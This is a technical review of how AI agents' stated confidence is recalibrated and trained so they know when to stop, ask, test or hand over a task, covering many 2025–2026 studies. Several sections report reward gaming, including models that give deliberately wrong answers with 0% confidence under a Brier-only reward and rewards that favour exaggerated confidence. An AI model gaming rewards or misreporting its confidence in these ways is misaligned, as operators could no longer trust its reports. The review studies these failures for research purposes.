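Fewer plans were right at 90% confidence than at 80%, so the correction maps both levels to 50%. On these records, the ECE falls from 0.296 to zero. If future plans follow the same pattern, the average expected loss falls from 18.0 to 12.0. Most of the gain comes from testing the plans at 99% instead of acting on them. The rest comes from redoing the plans at 60%, which were not worth testing.

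Half of the forty plans now at 50% are wrong, and the corrected confidence can't be used to tell which. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves this limit for any correction that keeps higher confidences strictly above lower ones. Such a correction preserves the order of the tasks, so the AUROC stays the same, and any group of tasks that a threshold selects afterwards could have been selected before with a different threshold. Isotonic regression can also create ties. In the table, the tie raises the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.744, because the plans at 90% no longer rank above the plans at 80%, which are correct more often. But isotonic regression can't separate two plans that had the same stated confidence, and it can merge confidence levels that really differ in accuracy.

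Shen tested eleven small, older models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 1B answered about a quarter of the school science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.687. Isotonic regression fitted to 200 labelled questions cut the ECE to 0.028, but the AUROC for the model's confidence was only 0.516. The corrected confidence scores therefore accurately reflected how often the model fails but were nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. Across all the models and both sets of questions, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves an operator fewer places to set a threshold.

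Platt scaling avoids the merging by fitting a smooth curve with two parameters. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which moves every confidence towards 50% or away from it. It can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, so it can't calibrate a model that is usually wrong but always more than 50% confident. For Gemma, it left an ECE of 0.262, compared with 0.030 for Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) likewise found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while isotonic regression and Platt scaling did about equally well.

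### Calibrate-Then-Act

In Calibrate-Then-Act, Ding and colleagues put the estimated probabilities in the prompt and let the model work out what to do. They first checked that a model could do this by having Qwen3-8B play 100 games of the prize-in-a-box game with three boxes. The model followed the best policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting, in 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning.

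#### Answering from memory or looking it up

The first realistic task used 1,000 questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset. The model could answer from memory or retrieve a document first, but retrieving multiplied its reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65.

Ding and colleagues included the average success rate with a document in the agent's prompt. To estimate the chance of success without one, they asked the model for its confidence and corrected that figure using isotonic regression fitted on separate questions. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

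| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with reasoning and the corrected estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Correcting the model's estimate improved calibration greatly but reward only slightly. The corrected estimate added 0.010 to the reward, which could be chance with 1,000 questions, while letting the model reason added 0.039. In a plot of the model's decisions, the corrected estimate produced a clear boundary between retrieving and answering, close to the ideal one. Without it, the decisions had little visible structure.

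The table also helps show how much the model gained by telling questions apart. A rule based only on the two average success rates, 22.6% and 57.8%, would retrieve whenever the discount was above their ratio, 0.39, and would earn about 0.26. The model with reasoning earned more than that even without the estimate, so it must have been able to distinguish, to some extent, the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, even though its stated confidence was far too high.

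#### Reading a file of unknown format

In the second task, the agent had to write code that loads a data file and answers a question about it. It wasn't told which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip the first row. Each unit test revealed one of these details, and running the code showed whether a guess had worked. Each test and run reduced the final reward. The file's name contained hints such as "_eu", so Ding and colleagues trained a very small separate model to estimate the probability of each format from the name. Its top prediction was right 67% of the time.

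Including these probabilities in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Ding and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning. Its average reward reached 0.259 when it was trained with the ordinary prompt and 0.268 when the training prompt included the probabilities.

Ordinary training used the same files and rewards, so the model could in principle have learned what the names meant. Instead, it always ran a unit test before first attempting the code, regardless of the penalties for testing and running code. The model trained with the probabilities often guessed the format when the penalty for running code was small and tested first when it was large. The next table shows its gain in average reward over the other approaches, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

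| Price of running the code | Gain over always testing first | Gain over running a best guess first | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a test | +0.085* | +0.015 | +0.022* |
| One test | +0.051* | +0.006 | +0.012* |
| Two tests | +0.017* | +0.015 | +0.003 |
| Four tests | −0.002 | +0.029* | −0.001 |

The trained model never significantly beat both fixed habits at any single price. Its advantage comes from switching between them, so an operator whose prices never change could do about as well by choosing the right habit once. The gain over ordinary training also disappears when running code is expensive, because testing first is then close to the best policy.

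A bad estimate can be worse for an agent than no estimate. When Ding and colleagues replaced the format probabilities with a uniform guess, the reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251, slightly below the reward from ordinary training. When they swapped the right and wrong formats, putting 95% on the wrong one, it fell to 0.203. An operator who gives an agent a confident estimate therefore needs to know that the estimate still matches the task.

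### Calculating the value of each question

Dong and colleagues leave less of the decision to the model. Their method takes probabilities from the model, uses them to compute the value of information, and compares that value with the penalty for asking a question. Each turn has five steps.

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each disease the patient might have.
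2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer under every possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the program adds the question and that answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The program then finds the best action under the new probabilities.
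5. The program works out each question's net value, as described earlier, and asks the question with the highest one if it is positive. Otherwise the agent acts.

For example, suppose an agent gains 10 points for a right diagnosis and loses 0.05 points for asking a question. The model assigns a probability of 60% to disease A and 40% to disease B, so diagnosing A now has an expected value of 6 points. The answer to the question is equally likely to be yes or no. "Yes" would raise the probability of A to 90%, and "no" would lower it to 30%, in which case the agent would diagnose B, with a probability of 70%. The expected value after the answer is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8, so the net value of asking is 8 − 6 − 0.05 = 1.95. If a right diagnosis were worth only 1 point, the net value would be 0.15.

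#### Results against tuned thresholds

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold, and tried several settings of each.

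They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This comparison is demanding because an operator would rarely know the best setting in advance. But an alternative scored higher in at least five cases in their detailed results, so they must have counted the smaller gaps as matches. In one of these cases, which combined animal games and diagnoses with questions priced at 0.01, the method scored 14.14 with GPT-4.1, while simply asking up to twenty questions scored 14.40. The best confidence threshold scored 11.49.

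The thresholds did badly partly because the confidence they relied on was too high. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-4.1 got 59% of the animals and 65% of the diseases right, though some of those games may have ended because the questions ran out. The value calculation made it ask more questions (an average of 11.8 instead of 8.5 for animals, and 8.1 instead of 6.5 for diseases), and its accuracy rose to 76% and 78%. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and the threshold would have ended the conversation with that wrong answer. With the value calculation, the model kept asking, and by the thirteenth question its diagnosis had changed.

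In a separate comparison using Gemini, the method did better than the best alternative when the penalty for each question was small, but worse when it was large. It led by 0.34 at a penalty of 0.01 and by 1.36 at 0.05, but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while never asking anything scored zero.

#### When the beliefs are overconfident

The calculation doesn't correct the model's probabilities against past outcomes, so it doesn't protect an agent that starts out too sure. Dong and colleagues found these probabilities reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. In the example above, suppose the model gives A a 90% probability when the true figure is 60%. A "no" would leave A at 72%, so neither answer would change the diagnosis and the question would appear worthless. The agent would act at once for an expected value of 6,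 giving up a net gain of 1.95. For this question, the same thing happens whenever the model's probability for A is above about 77%.

Overconfidence about the answers has the opposite effect and can make the program ask worthless questions. If the probabilities are correct, the belief before a question equals the average of the beliefs after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The method does not enforce this, because the model estimates each set of probabilities separately instead of using Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance now and would give it 70% after either answer. The question is worthless because neither answer would change the diagnosis, but the program calculates a gain of 1 and asks it.

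This second error could explain the losses at high prices. Under this rule, an agent with correct probabilities asks only when asking one question and then deciding is better than acting at once, so on average it should do no worse than if it had acted at once. Gemini's score of −0.96 therefore suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions.

Many requests have too many possible meanings to list in advance. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model propose five meanings, then simulates one answer to each question under each meaning. This makes the value-of-information calculation feasible, but the calculation leaves out any meaning the model didn't propose, so the agent can still be certain of a misreading.

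### Handing over partway through

Shaikh applies the same design to an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model partway through its output. The operator first collects runs of the weaker model with known outcomes and records signals such as the spread of its token probabilities. The operator then fits and recalibrates a function that estimates the chance of success from those signals. The program updates this estimate after every token and hands over the task when the estimate falls below a threshold.

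The simplest threshold is the indifference threshold described earlier, where finishing alone and escalating now have the same expected cost. Let b be the weaker model's chance of success, q the stronger model's, L the loss from a wrong answer, F the fee for escalating, k the cost of each remaining step and n the number of those steps. The agent should escalate when:

b < q − F/L + nk/L

In Shaikh's simulation this threshold starts at 0.83, above the weaker model's average success rate of 60%, so the agent escalates many tasks before it has learned anything about them. A full calculation that includes the value of waiting puts the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it rises to 0.75. If a price changes, the operator only has to recalculate the thresholds, because the fitted function doesn't depend on prices.

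#### The first test on real models

Shaikh tested the approach on 257 short Python tasks, using the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks the smaller one failed, so even perfect escalation would have raised the success rate only to 83.3%.

Shaikh published three predictions before running the test. The first was that escalating during the work would beat both choosing a model in advance and escalating after a finished answer. The test compared it only with escalating after a finished answer, and the prediction held. To reach about 75% accuracy, escalating during the work took 14,841 tokens, compared with 21,273 for waiting until the end. It handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average after 29% of the smaller model's answer. The 14,841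 tokens are slightly fewer than the smaller model uses alone, but this count treats tokens from both models equally. The larger model needs much more computation per token.

The second prediction was that the estimate would get steadily better at separating successes from failures. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, with a flat stretch in the middle where some wrong answers looked confident and some right ones looked uncertain. Shaikh counts the prediction as confirmed despite the flat stretch. A program that escalates early therefore acts on a weaker estimate than one that waits.

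The third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration error grows, has not been tested. It matters most for Shaikh's argument because the claim that calibration limits the method rests on the loss bound and the simulation. The test also used a single fixed threshold instead of the full calculation, so it did not measure how much accounting for the value of waiting helps with real models.

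### Asking for more kinds of uncertainty

An operator without data on past outcomes may try to correct the agent's decisions through the prompt alone. Matsnev (2026) tested this approach in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. At every step, the agent gave one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how much the user's request left unspecified. The instructions required it to ask for clarification if the second number was at least 0.5. One comparison prompt asked only for confidence in the action, and another also kept the earlier answers in the agent's context.

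Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had a detail removed, such as the colour of a shirt or the object to move. A prompt that asked about the request separately helped agents decide when to seek clarification. Compared with the simplest prompt, it raised the average F1, which combines precision and recall as in HiL-Bench, from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. However, because half the tasks lacked a detail, an agent that asked for clarification on every task would score 0.67. The average agent did little better than that on household tasks and worse on shopping tasks, although GLM-4.7 scored 0.76 on shopping.

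The best threshold differed widely between models. On household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.64 to 0.07 but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.72 to 0.88. The same confidence value evidently meant different things for different models, and recalibration addresses this problem.

The extra number did not fix the agents' confidence in their actions. GPT-5.1's ECE stayed between 0.24 and 0.66 across all three prompts and five sets of tasks, and the model was consistently overconfident. Matsnev concludes that such figures need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. Combining them over a run can also mislead. When Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidences on the standard household tasks with random numbers and multiplied them in the same way, the product still separated successes from failures with an AUROC above 0.9, because failing runs were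 longer.

Average success across all models and tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% when the agent kept its earlier answers, and to 27.0% when it also rated the request. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and argues that reporting uncertainty uses up reasoning that the agent needs for the task. In some failed runs, the agent argued at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to its next action. But with about 2,500 runs per prompt, a drop of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance. The pattern also varied. For GPT-5.1 on standard shopping tasks, keeping earlier answers raised success from 31.9% to 41.8%, but rating the request as well lowered it to 26.1%. Agents that rate requests also ask for clarification at different times, which could change their success for reasons unrelated to reasoning effort.

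### Labels, stable tasks and known costs

Recalibration needs past tasks with known outcomes, and the number it needs grows with the stakes. In the database example, the agent should skip the test only if the plan has at least a 95.5% chance of being right. To be 95% sure that plans at a given confidence level meet this standard, an operator needs about 66 past plans at that level, all of which were right. If a wrong plan costs 1,000 instead of 100, the standard rises to 99.6% and the number of past plans needed rises to about 750.

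Studies typically have a few hundred labels. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used 500 labelled tickets to recalibrate each model. Shen used 200 questions per task to try to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a model would be wrong on at most 20% of the questions it answered without help. The guarantee was possible for three of 22 combinations of model and task, and for none when the limit was 10%. Shaikh came within about 1% of the lowest possible cost after 25 labelled runs, but this was in a simulation where the signal was clear and behaved exactly as the theory assumed.

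Once an operator starts using the rule, new labels become harder to collect. If the agent hands over every low-confidence task, nobody learns how many it would have solved, much as the managers in He's model never saw the candidates they didn't interview. An operator can avoid this by occasionally letting the agent finish such a task in a setting where a mistake is harmless.

The correction also has to come from tasks like those the agent will face. Shen set thresholds on science questions and then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Recalibrating on the new questions nearly solved the problem for one model, but Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, still exceeded the limit by about 30 points.

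A correction can become inaccurate even within a single task. *TASR* (2026) studies agents that search repeatedly before answering. When a model rated its confidence in an answer as 5, it was right 44% of the time after the first round of searching and 64% after the fifth, so the method fits a separate correction for each round. By the fourth round, the model gave every question a 5, and no correction to that score could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The stopping rule therefore uses the model's token probabilities instead.

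Finally, someone has to set the penalties for checks, questions and mistakes. Dong and colleagues' method takes the value of a right answer and the penalty for a question as given, although they describe it as parameter-free. Moderate errors in these values may do little damage. When the true penalty per question was 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 9.10 on the animal games and diagnoses with the penalty wrongly set at 0.01, and 9.07 with the correct penalty. The damage can be much larger when an error moves a decision across a threshold, as it did for the agent that set the loss from a wrong migration at 30 instead of 100 and skipped a test it should have run.

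## Training agents to stop at the right time

A developer who can train the model may be able to fix a stopping error in the model itself instead of correcting for it afterwards. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn more reward in training, so the choice of reward affects whether an agent learns to admit doubt, run another check or finish quickly.

### Rewards for guessing and rewards for honesty

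Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including saying that it doesn't know. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so guessing is better than admitting doubt whenever p is above zero. The reward also doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence, so an agent that claims 99% every time earns as much as an honest one.

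A proper scoring rule fixes the second problem, because under such a rule the honest probability earns the most on average. One example is a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. If the agent states a confidence of c, its expected reward is:

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. An agent that is right 80% of the time earns 0.84 on average if it states 80%, and 0.80 if it states 99%.

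Similar-looking rewards can encourage an agent to exaggerate its confidence. If the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), an agent that is right 80% of the time averages 0.68 by stating 80% and 0.80 by stating 100%.

### Why an honest report is not enough

In the database example, an agent could truthfully state that its plan has an 80% chance of being right and then migrate without running the test. It would receive the highest calibration reward its evidence allows, but its excess loss would be 12.1.

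A reward for accurate confidence can also lead to too much checking. Before the test, an honest agent expects a Brier reward of 0.84. After the test, its confidence moves to 97% or 31%, and its average reward rises to 0.925. This gain of 0.085 is the same whether the test costs 2 or 50, so an agent that maximized this reward would run every test that could change its confidence.

Stopping at the right time earns the highest reward only if the reward accounts for both the harm from a mistake and the cost of each check. In this example, if the reward is the negative of the total cost, testing first earns the most. If the test cost 50, redoing the plan would earn more.

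### Learning from near-identical histories

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly on when to stop, using pairs of histories that differ in one important fact. For medical diagnosis, they started with conversations between a doctor and a patient, both played by language models, and prepared the training data in five steps.

1. Find the point where success jumps. After each question and answer, Llama-3.1-8B makes 50 diagnoses from the conversation so far. The method looks for a single exchange that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points.
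2. Build a twin without the key fact. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, and tries again until the success rate is below 30%.
3. Label the original conversation "stop" and its twin "continue".
4. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each label.
5. Fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce the reason and then the decision.

Suppose a patient's last answer reveals that their chest pain comes with sudden fear, which suggests a panic attack. In the twin conversation, the doctor might ask about allergies instead. Both have the same number of questions, so the model can't choose the right label by counting them.

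In the tests, a separate model asked 20 questions per conversation, and the trained model decided only when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match that model's average. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than the fixed rule. The original model and one given ordinary fine-tuning on randomly chosen points in the conversations did about as well as the rule. On skin conditions, which differed from the training cases, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the fixed rule.

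The mathematics version trains a model to decide when to stop reasoning and answer, so its results concern single answers, not agents that gather outside information. A point counts as "stop" if answering there succeeds more often than continuing. Changing one step rarely changes the result, so the twins are earlier points in the same reasoning. The twins are therefore also shorter, which makes the contrast less clean. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, CaRT solved more problems than the original model with fewer tokens.

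#### Which parts of the method helped

The twins produced most of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of its content, whereas training with the twins made its chance of stopping rise sharply at the points where the success rate jumped. Also training the model to state its confidence helped the simpler versions slightly but did not significantly improve the full method.

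The written reasons improved the overall results but made the model worse at telling originals from twins. The model chose correctly in 57% of these cases before training, 85% after training on twins alone, and 66% after training with the full method. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons still improve the model's internal representations. A simple classifier using those representations was right 77% of the time with reasons and 65% without, but the test covered only 31 conversations, too few to establish a difference.

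Only 51 of the 261 test conversations contained a sudden jump in success, so the method's clearest training signal comes from uncommon cases. The labels also don't account for the burden of asking a question or the harm from a wrong diagnosis. In a reinforcement learning variant, the model received a reward of 1 for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. An agent that learned this rule perfectly would stop at the same success rate for a mild rash as for a possible heart attack. The variant tended to produce longer conversations and did not improve performance in mathematics.

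### Rewarding questions and searches

Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-32B to choose what to ask, which CaRT doesn't do. They used HiL-Bench's tasks with planted gaps, training one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and tested on 30 other tasks of each kind. The agent earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, from 0 to 1.

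In a task with four gaps, this reward gives a successful question 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and an unsuccessful one loses 0.1. Another question is therefore worth asking if its chance of finding a gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. An agent that finds all four gaps earns 2.2 if it asks four questions, 0.6 if it asks 20, and −2.4 if it asks 50. Moderate overasking therefore still earns a positive reward, but asking 50 questions does worse than asking none.

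Training improved both precision and recall on the held-out tasks, and the models solved more of them. The model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, though less than a model trained on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. The transfer suggests that it learned something general, but every task was missing information, so the model may have partly learned that there is always something to ask. Testing it on complete requests would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

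Planting gaps takes a lot of human work. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) needs only the right final answer. It removes the user's reply from the conversation and measures how far this lowers the probability a second model gives the right answer. That drop is the reward for the question, and it is added to a reward for the final answer. The second model stays fixed during training, so the measure doesn't shift as the agent changes. But the method rewards a question for making the right answer more likely even if the agent would have given that answer anyway, so it can reward questions that had no value for the decision.

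#### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce both unnecessary searches and failures to search when needed in a 3-billion-parameter model. A run earned a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and every token in its search queries had a probability above 0.4. If the model didn't search, a correct answer was enough. Training from scratch with this reward did not produce effective searching, so they started from a model that had already learned to search.

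Average accuracy across seven sets of questions was 34.4% with the confidence condition and 30.9% after the same further training without it. With the condition, 19.9% of searches were needless and 34.7% of steps without a search were wrong, compared with 21.1% and 42.0% when the condition was left out.

The training helped, but it may not have improved the agent's estimate of its own knowledge. A model can meet the condition by becoming more confident in its wording, and a threshold of 0.2 gave almost the same accuracy, 34.1%. The reward also does not penalize searches, so the agent has no direct incentive to skip one that helps only slightly.

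### Predicting an agent's success during a run

Hathidara rewarded an agent for the accuracy of its confidence instead of for its choice to stop. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B estimated how likely the whole run was to succeed, and each estimate later earned a Brier reward, which was higher the closer the estimate was to the run's outcome. In the live training, the agent attempted each task six times, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reinforced the attempts and confidence estimates that scored above the group average.

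Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs. The last two columns of the table show how well the model's confidence predicted success after controlling for step number and output length.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
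| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The model therefore learned more than just the tendency of long runs to fail. Six forms of confidence reward gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, from 0.82 to 0.88. One was the absolute difference, which rewards exaggeration, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model reported its probabilities honestly.

When Hathidara trained the agent on live ALFWorld tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent lowering its average confidence toward the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. That share was only 5.7%, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A forecast of 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of 0.054. The untrained agent scored 0.250 and the trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so even the best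 version was only slightly better than that constant forecast.

Discrimination also improved, but mainly between tasks. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognizing from the start which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator could use such a forecast to decide at the start which tasks to hand over, but it would be less useful for judging whether a particular run had gone wrong. In live TextWorld tasks, the agent got better at comparing attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run.

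The ALFWorld agent succeeded at roughly 20% of tasks both before and after training. It had no option to stop early or escalate, so the experiment doesn't show whether better forecasts lead to better stopping.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) splits each agent's run into a part that does the task and a part that assesses the result. It applies the task reward only to the first part and the confidence reward only to the second. Without this separation, a reward for calibration can make the agent's work on the task worse.

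### When calibration rewards failure

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected Brier reward is 1 − p(1 − p). This reward is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model that is unsure of its answer can therefore get a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

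Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained small models on single answers to factual and mathematical questions, not on agent tasks. When they used only the Brier reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer removes the incentive. With the Brier score subtracted from that reward, an honest report earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which always rises with p, the chance of being right. But if the Brier score has twice the weight, an honest report earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better to give up on hard questions and earn zero. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA questions after the researchers removed some of the source texts.

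| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double weight had almost no effect on one set of math questions but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. So a model trained with a bad incentive won't necessarily learn to exploit it.

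Xuan and colleagues, who trained agents that use tools, objected to a different feature of the combined reward. Right and wrong answers earn the same when the agent states 0% confidence. Their alternative gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, so a right answer always earns more, whatever confidence the agent states.

A developer can also choose a proper reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One reward in Tan and colleagues' comparison gives a model that states confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. The Brier reward penalizes the two errors equally. In most of their tests, such asymmetric rewards shifted the model's confidence in the intended direction. Penalizing overconfidence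 more could help where a mistake does far more harm than an unnecessary check. However, on one set of mathematics questions, the reward also cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

### Putting the target in the prompt

Users differ in how much error they can accept. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to adjust to a confidence target stated in the prompt, again for single answers. With a target of t, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above t.

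An earlier model trained with this reward ignored the target. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point when the target is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%. But after the division, each wrong answer counts as −1.73 and each right answer as 0.58 at both targets, so the higher penalty has no effect. Without the division, a wrong answer counts as −1.5 at the 50% target and −7.5 at the 90% target.

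He and colleagues dropped the division. To keep training stable, they gradually shrank all the rewards at high targets, which leaves the best choice unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions Qwen3-4B declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Training can therefore produce the response to stakes that was mostly missing when Wang, Zhou and colleagues stated a penalty in the prompt.

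The model still fell short of the highest target and remained seriously weak on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points and would have scored better by declining every question.

There is a close link between this reward and a reward for honest confidence. Multiply the rewards by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence c should answer at every target below c. Adding up its rewards over all those targets and doubling the total gives:

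- for a right answer, 2∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
- for a wrong answer, −2∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²

These are exactly the rewards for a right answer combined with the Brier score. Training an agent to report an honest probability is therefore equivalent to training it to choose between answering and declining at every target at once, with equal weight on each. A developer who expects only high-stakes tasks may prefer to concentrate training on high targets.

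### Shorter reasoning from confidence training alone

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, trained models only to predict confidence, but the models also stopped reasoning sooner. The researchers paused each model during mathematics problems, made it answer, and trained it to predict the average probability of that answer's tokens from the reasoning so far. Although the training did not reward short reasoning, four models afterwards used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across mathematics, science and coding questions, while their average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less.

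Controls on two of the models show that the reduction in tokens depended on the real labels, which cut token use by 11.7% and 9.7%. Shuffled labels changed it by −0.1% and +4.0%, and labels that recorded whether the answer was correct changed it by +5.9% and −2.9%.

Better calibration probably doesn't explain the savings, since labels based on correctness should teach calibration more directly. Hosseini and colleagues don't treat their own labels as calibrated probabilities, and it is unclear why learning them shortens reasoning. The result also comes from models that reason without gathering new evidence. An agent that confidently misreads a request might stop sooner and still be wrong.

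### Rewarding the final result

A reward for the final result, minus the price of each check, accounts for everything that should affect when an agent stops. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which an agent could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. The untrained agent found the best option early but inspected all 14, paying 134 and finishing with a net value of −40.71. The trained agent chose the same option after eight inspections, paying 27 and finishing with a net value of 66.29. This is one selected pair of runs, so it doesn't show the average size of the effect.

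Such a reward doesn't ensure that the agent adapts to the penalties for its actions. Ding and colleagues' model, for example, learned to run a unit test first whatever the penalties were, unless its prompt included the probability of each file format.

A good average reward can also hide early stopping. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), agents had to work out which object a user meant, which could take several questions. Agents trained with one reinforcement learning method earned about as much reward as a model fine-tuned on examples. But they asked the right number of questions in only 65% of cases that needed two and 34% of those that needed three, compared with 89% and 67% for the fine-tuned model. In most of their errors, they answered too early, usually by one question.

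One reason may be that an agent can't learn the value of information until it can use it well. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that outcome rewards rose during training without a matching rise in information gathering. When an agent fails to update its beliefs after a useful answer, the question adds little to its reward, so training doesn't reinforce asking.

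*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) offers a way to train an agent's choice to stop that accounts for how the choice affects its payoff. Suppose that an agent's net payoff would be 5 if it stopped now, and 4, 8 or 7 if it stopped after one, two or three more tools. The best plan is to stop after two, so stopping now loses 3 and continuing to the third tool loses 1. The paper proves that the total loss is always the sum of the amounts by which each wrong choice lowers the best payoff still available. A developer should therefore weight the training examples by those amounts instead of counting every mistake equally.

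### Choosing what to train

| Training target | Data needed | When prices change | Ways to score well without stopping well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | The outcome of each run | A program can calculate a new threshold | Report the average every time, or fail on purpose and state 0% |
| Choice to stop or continue | The success rate at many points in each run | New labels and retraining, unless the prompt includes the price | Stop at a typical length |
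| Final result minus costs | Many runs in an environment with known prices | Retraining, unless training varied the prices | Guess if mistakes are free, or spam questions if they are free |

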